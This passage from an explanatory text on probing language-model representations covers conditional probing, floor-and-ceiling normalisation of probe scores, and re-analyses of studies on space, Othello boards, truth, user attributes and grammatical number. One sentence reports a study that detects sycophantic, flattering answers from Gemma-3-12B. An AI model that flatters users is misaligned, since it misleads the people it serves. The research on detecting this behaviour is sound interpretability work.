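|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselined on the input layer | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Conditional on the input layer | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Baselined on the previous layer | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Conditional on the previous layer | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The first two rows confirm that conditioning on the input layer moves the peak deeper. The peak moved much further for words with their most common tag than for words with unusual tags, although Kunz and Kuhlmann expected the unusual tags to be responsible for the shift because they depend most on context. In four of the seven models, the unusual tags even peaked earlier than the common ones. This fits the formula for the gap between the two scores, because conditioning adds back the information in the word vectors, which is mainly each word's usual tag.

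In the last two rows, the largest gains come in the first layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann sum the positive gains across all layers and compute each layer's share. On average, the first three layers contribute about 76% of the total for both kinds of tags, 67% for parents and 61% for grandparents. They conclude that the features that help most on these tasks are surprisingly shallow.

Hewitt and colleagues' figures for RoBERTa support this for syntax but not for sentiment. Layer 1 alone accounts for 87% of the total reduction in part-of-speech loss and 76% of the reduction for dependency labels. It does not reduce sentiment loss, which then falls gradually until layer 7.

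Conditioning on the previous layer gives almost the same result as simple subtraction, whereas conditioning on the input layer has a clear effect. Small losses that add up across layers could explain the difference. At RoBERTa's last layer, 0.045 bits of part-of-speech information in the word vectors are no longer accessible. Spread evenly over twelve layers, that is less than 0.004 bits per layer, too little to notice when comparing neighbouring layers.

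Local gains also have a bookkeeping problem. Applying the formula for the gap at each layer and adding up the results gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} I_{\mathcal{V}}(R_i \to Y \mid R_{i-1}) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R_L \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(R_0 \to Y) + \sum_{i=1}^{L} I_{\mathcal{V}}(R_{i-1} \to Y \mid R_i).$$

The last sum is the total information that became inaccessible across the layers. If a property fades in one layer and returns in a later one, the local gains count it twice. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that such oscillations would undermine their local scores. They also acknowledge that a transformer's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, can carry information past a layer.

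The first layer's share of the gain for unusual tags also varies greatly between models, from 3% in the Turkish model to 55% in the Finnish one. The models differ in training data as well as language, so the experiment cannot explain this variation.

### Word identity and inflection in current models

ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019. Whether conditioning matters as much for newer models depends on whether word identity also becomes harder to read in their deeper layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) trained probes on 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. The probes tested for a word's *lexeme*, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

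Linear probes identified the lexeme with 80 to 100% accuracy in the early layers of the English models, and less accurately in later layers. Larger decoder-only models kept more of this accuracy than BERT and similar encoders. Accuracy fell most in Turkish, from 95% to 25% on average, while in Russian and Chinese it was still 60 to 80% in later layers. Accuracy on inflection, by contrast, stayed between about 90 and 100% across all layers in English, and between about 80 and 90% even in Turkish.

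Li and Subramani suggest that the models gradually lose the identity of the current word but keep grammatical features because these constrain the form of the output. They also mention a simpler explanation for part of the contrast. The lexeme task is harder to begin with, since there are far more lexemes than inflections and most errors involve rare words. But this difficulty is the same at every layer, so it cannot by itself explain why lexeme accuracy falls with depth.

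Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes. Li and Subramani infer that the high lexeme accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. The near-zero selectivity does not support this inference, because a probe solves the control task by recognising the word, which is also how it finds the lexeme. Its accuracy on the two tasks should therefore be similar however well the vectors encode the lexeme.

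Baselined and conditional scores diverge because word identity fades, so baselined probing probably understates what the deeper layers of current models add on properties that depend heavily on the word. Inflection should be such a property, since "walked" is nearly always a past form, yet its probing accuracy barely falls. Accuracy may be too coarse to reveal the loss. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech accuracy fell by only 0.7 points between layers 4 and 12 while the log-loss rose by 38%, and a similar change could easily be missed in an accuracy curve that stays between 90 and 100%. Li and Subramani's linear probes are regressions that do not output probabilities, so testing this would require softmax probes trained on each layer with and without the input vectors.

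## Reading a score against what the input already gives away

A conditional score measures how much a representation adds to a baseline, but it has no fixed maximum. If a word's identity almost determines its part of speech, even a perfect representation of the context adds very little. The score is also low if the whole input reveals little about the property. In both cases a good representation can look like a poor one. Garg proposes measuring how much a representation could have added and reporting the share of this that a probe recovers.

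### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg mostly studies numerical properties and scores a predictor by the share of the property's variance that it explains, which is a rescaled V-information. Let $B$ be a set of simple inputs that the researcher declares in advance, and let $X$ be the full input, which includes $B$. The *floor* $F$ and the *ceiling* $C$ are the highest scores that any predictor could reach from each:

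$$F = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid B)]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

The best possible predictor gives the average of $Y$ for each value of its input, and its remaining error is the conditional variance in the numerator. A network computes $R$ from $X$, so no probe on $R$ can score above $C$. A probe can score below $F$, because $R$ may have lost something that $B$ contains. The *headroom* is $C - F$, and the normalised score is the share of it that a probe with score $s$ recovers:

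$$U = \frac{s - F}{C - F}.$$

Garg applied this to scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, to test whether it represents how precisely each gene is measured in a set of cells. The simple input was sequencing depth, which is roughly the amount of genetic material counted per cell. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Depth alone scored 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, and the ceiling was 0.97 on both. The probe therefore recovered nearly the same share of the headroom between depth alone and the ceiling on each dataset, 57% and 52%.

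The numerator $s - F$ is the subtraction used in baselined probing and has the same drawback. Garg therefore defines a conditional version, which replaces $s$ with the score of a probe on $B$ and $R$ together. With the best possible predictors, the conditional version is at least $U$ and at most 1.

### Two ways to run out of headroom

Suppose the property depends on the simple inputs and a hidden quantity $Z$, so that $Y = f(B,Z)$, and let $A$ be the rest of the input, which gives evidence about $Z$. By the law of total variance,

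$$C - F = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \mid B\right)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

The headroom therefore measures how much the best prediction of $Y$ moves when one learns $A$. Garg proves two upper bounds on it.

The prediction can hardly move if $Y$ barely depends on $Z$, which Garg calls *weak target sensitivity*. If changing $Z$ by one unit never changes $Y$ by more than $L(B)$, then

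$$C - F \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[L(B)^2 \operatorname{Var}(Z \mid B)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

As $L(B)$ shrinks, the simple inputs predict almost everything that the full input does, and the floor rises to the ceiling.

The prediction also hardly moves if $A$ reveals little about $Z$, which is *weak identification*. If $Y$ varies by at most $M$ over all values of $Z$, then

$$C - F \le \frac{M^2\, I(A;Z \mid B)}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

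with the conditional mutual information in nats. To see why, compare one's beliefs about $Z$ before and after learning $A$. The prediction moves by at most $M$ times the total variation distance between the two. Pinsker's inequality says that the square of this distance is at most half their Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose average is the conditional mutual information. Here the ceiling falls to the floor.

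### A data shift that looks like a worse representation

To test the method where the exact floor and ceiling are available, Garg trained small transformers to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Each example has 32 studies, and the network receives each study's result and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effect varies between studies with variance $\tau^2$, which the network does not receive. The best estimate weights each study by $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, so the network has to infer $\tau^2$ from the scatter of the results. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight, with the sampling variances as the simple inputs.

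Garg then tested the trained networks on noisier studies, in which the median share of the variance due to sampling error was 71% instead of 31%. In the largest network, which has about 794,000 parameters, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The exact ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. Weak identification, which lowered the ceiling, therefore caused about four fifths of the loss of headroom between the floor and the ceiling. The probe recovered 82% of this headroom, up from 78%.

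Garg also ran conditional probing on the same network, using linear predictors for every quantity. The values are averages over five training runs, so the last row is not exactly the ratio of the two rows above it.

| Quantity | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.95 | 0.95 |

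The data became less informative, and the network kept the same share of the information that was left. The conditional gain alone would make it look as if the representation had become about half as informative.

The 95% should not be taken literally. A network can make information easier for a linear probe to extract, so a linear ceiling is not a true limit, and the exact headroom on the original data was 0.81, not 0.62. But the exact values lead to the same conclusion about the shift.

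The network's estimates did get worse. On the original data, its error was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knows $\tau^2$. On the shifted data, it was about twice as large. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because $\tau^2$ is harder to infer from noisier studies. Garg did not compute the lowest error possible without knowing $\tau^2$, so the network may also be making poor use of information that it still represents.

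### Maps, boards, truth and users

Garg also re-read four published studies of language models and a game-playing model, using surface features, such as counts of short letter sequences, as the simple inputs. These counts nearly determine the original text, so a reader who knew everything about the world could predict as much from them as from the text. Garg's floors are lower because their predictors learn only from the probe's training examples. A score above such a floor shows that the model contributes something, either from its earlier training or from its computation. Computing the floor does not require access to the model.

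In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names through Llama-2, Meta's family of language models, and trained linear probes to predict where each place is or when each person, work or headline dates from. Garg computed floors from the spelling of the names and set the ceiling to 1.

| Dataset | Floor | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Share recovered (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
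| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

Spelling predicts location surprisingly well, partly because some names include a state, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still score far above the floor on the world and US datasets, so those results stand. For New York, the larger model's score lies within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's lies below that interval. This weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities, since the larger model may score higher because it makes better use of borough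 names and street numbers.

Garg's comparison does not show that Llama-2 has no map of New York. Garg probed the spelling and the model's vectors separately, so the vectors may contain information about these places that is not in the spelling, while the linear probe on the vectors misses some of the spelling cues. A probe on both together would test this.

Beating the spelling floor also does not prove that a model represents coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might represent only which country a place is in, while the probe learns where the countries are. When they left whole countries out of the probe's training data, the probe's error on Llama-2-70B rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The probe usually placed the missing countries in the right direction but not at the right position. For missing boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.26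 to 0.43, which fits Garg's result.

In Othello, a move flips the opponent's discs that lie between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves legally, without showing it a board. When classifying squares as black, white or empty, a non-linear probe was wrong on 1.7% of them at the best layer, compared with about 26% for a probe on an untrained network. Linear probes were always wrong on more than 20%.

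Garg's richest baseline is the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, so the gap between this baseline and the maximum score is due to flipping. That maximum is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

| Labels and probe | Floor | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty, non-linear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
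| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The last row uses the finding in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of its owner and whose turn it is, which explains why linear probes for colour do so badly. When Garg gave a linear probe the network's vectors as well as the flip-free board, its accuracy rose by 18 percentage points for mine/theirs labels but did not rise for black/white labels.

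The linear black/white score is therefore no evidence that the network tracks flips. But Li and colleagues had based their claim on the non-linear probe. Garg's version of that probe was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' own version was right on 98.3% of squares, which would cover about nine tenths of the gap between the same floor and a perfect score. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) adds support for their claim from seven types of language model, with up to 99% accuracy at identifying board positions without supervised probes.

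Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Truth* that large language models represent the truth of a statement along a single direction. Garg found that wording alone predicts truth little better than guessing in most of their datasets, but scores 0.97 and 0.99 in two that compare numbers. For example, a statement that some number is larger than ninety is usually false. High scores within these two datasets are therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth.

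Stronger evidence comes from testing probes on a different kind of statement. Probes trained on both number datasets judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier trained on the wording of the same statements reached 49%. This supports the original claim, but the probes could still be detecting something that tends to accompany truth, such as how plausible a sentence sounds.

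Some probes failed to transfer. A probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, trained only on "larger than" statements, classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly, and the wording classifier got none right. The probe had probably learned the size of the numbers, a cue that reverses between the two datasets. Training on both kinds of statement cancels that cue.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat's vectors that identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98% accuracy. Garg's wording classifier reached 92 to 98%. Language models had written the training conversations as role-plays meant to reveal these attributes, so the text itself contained the answers. When the wording classifier was trained on one model's role-plays and tested on another's,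 its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90%, so it had partly learned the first model's writing style.

The published accuracies therefore do not show whether the chatbot models its user. Testing this would require conversations in which the user gives fewer clues. In the original study's sessions with real people, the display became steadily more accurate for men over the conversation but improved little for women.

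Other recent work shows how much the floor varies. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier using weighted word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes on Gemma-3-12B at detecting flattering answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a much larger gap on the same scale, with probes at 0.97 and word counts at 0.83, because word counts miss phrases such as "not bad". Researchers can also lower the floor by choosing harder test data. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests with misleading wording to test whether probes could identify the capability each request requires. The probes were right 79% of the time, and the stronger text classifiers about 62%.

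### How far to trust the normalised score

The result depends on which simple inputs the researcher lets the baseline use. If the Othello baseline uses only the move number and the square's position, the floor is 0.62 and the non-linear black/white probe recovers 72% of the headroom, compared with 45% when the baseline is the flip-free board. A baseline that predicted some of the flips would lower the share further. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several increasingly rich baselines when there is no obvious choice.

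Underestimating the floor or ceiling also makes the recovered share too high, while setting an unknown ceiling to 1 makes a positive share too low. With the ceiling set to 1, Llama-2-70B recovers 77% of the headroom for world places. That share would be 88% if the true ceiling were 0.95, or 64% if the ceiling stayed at 1 but a better spelling model raised the floor to 0.75. The percentages for published studies are therefore rough, and Garg treats them that way.

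When there is very little headroom above the floor, the normalised score becomes meaningless. The education probe scored 0.96 against a floor of 0.97, and that difference of about one point produced a normalised score of −0.24. Comparing the raw scores is better in such cases.

### Content without use

A probe that recovers all the headroom still doesn't show that the network uses the property. Suppose two networks have identical weights up to layer 6, but only the first network's layer 7 uses the direction that encodes tense. Each sentence has the same layer 6 vector in both networks, so any measure that depends only on the vectors and the labels gives the same result for both. These measures include mutual information, V-information, codelength and the normalised score.

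Information that a model doesn't use can still be present in its output scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always chooses the same answer, even though the score of another candidate determines the correct answer exactly. The information is lost only when the model picks the highest score. Similarly, the 74% accuracy that Karim and colleagues found on wrong answers shows that the last layer contained the right answer, but not whether the information was lost in computing the scores or in choosing between them.

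In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) combined V-information with a test of whether BERT uses the information it encodes. They chose a task that BERT can't do reliably without information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Given a sentence with its verb hidden, such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", BERT has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go".

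For the subject noun, linear V-information about grammatical number was close to the maximum in every layer. For the hidden verb, it was zero at the input and rose to nearly the maximum by the middle layers, as BERT computed the number from the rest of the sentence.

They then removed the number from one word at one layer, using the same repeated deletion as Elazar and colleagues. If a linear probe has weights $\theta$, each step replaces the vector $r$ with

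$$r' = r - \frac{\theta \cdot r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta,$$

which deletes the direction the probe used. To remove all the number information that a linear probe could extract, they had to delete between 1 and 70 of the 768 directions, depending on the word and layer. The table shows the resulting drop in BERT's accuracy on the task, in percentage points.

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
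|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number removed from the noun | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number removed from the hidden verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Deleting equally many random directions lowered the score by at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point at other layers, so the damage comes from losing information about the number.

The noun's V-information is almost the same at layers 2 and 10, but deleting its grammatical number lowers performance by 27 points at layer 2 and not at all at layer 10. By layer 10, BERT has already passed the number on, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls what remains in the noun "leftover" information. Stopping the hidden verb's position from attending to the noun lowers performance by only about 10 points, while stopping every word from attending to the noun lowers it by up to 40. This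 suggests that much of the information reaches the verb through other words.

A network may use information even when deleting it has no effect. At layers 7 and 8, the hidden verb's vector contains nearly all the information about number, yet deleting that information has no effect, probably because later layers can recover it from other words.

A probe can also find a different encoding from the one the network uses. Lasri and colleagues trained one probe on nouns and verbs together, and it extracted nearly all the number information from both. Deleting the directions this probe used from the noun's representation hurt BERT's performance, but deleting them from the hidden verb's representation had little effect. BERT encodes number in largely separate directions for nouns and verbs, which the joint probe's high V-information did not reveal.

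They describe extractability as necessary but not sufficient for a network to use a property, citing the data-processing inequality. But the inequality implies only that the information must be present for the network to use it. A network with non-linear layers could use a property that no linear probe can extract, as in the exclusive-or example, so low linear V-information does not rule out use.

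Changing a property can provide stronger evidence than deleting it, because one can predict what the network should do next. Li and colleagues adjusted the Othello network's vectors until their probe reported a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 just by adding a probe direction to the vectors, so the network does use the board that the probes recover. But late in the game, it often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, which suggests it also has simpler ways of finding them.
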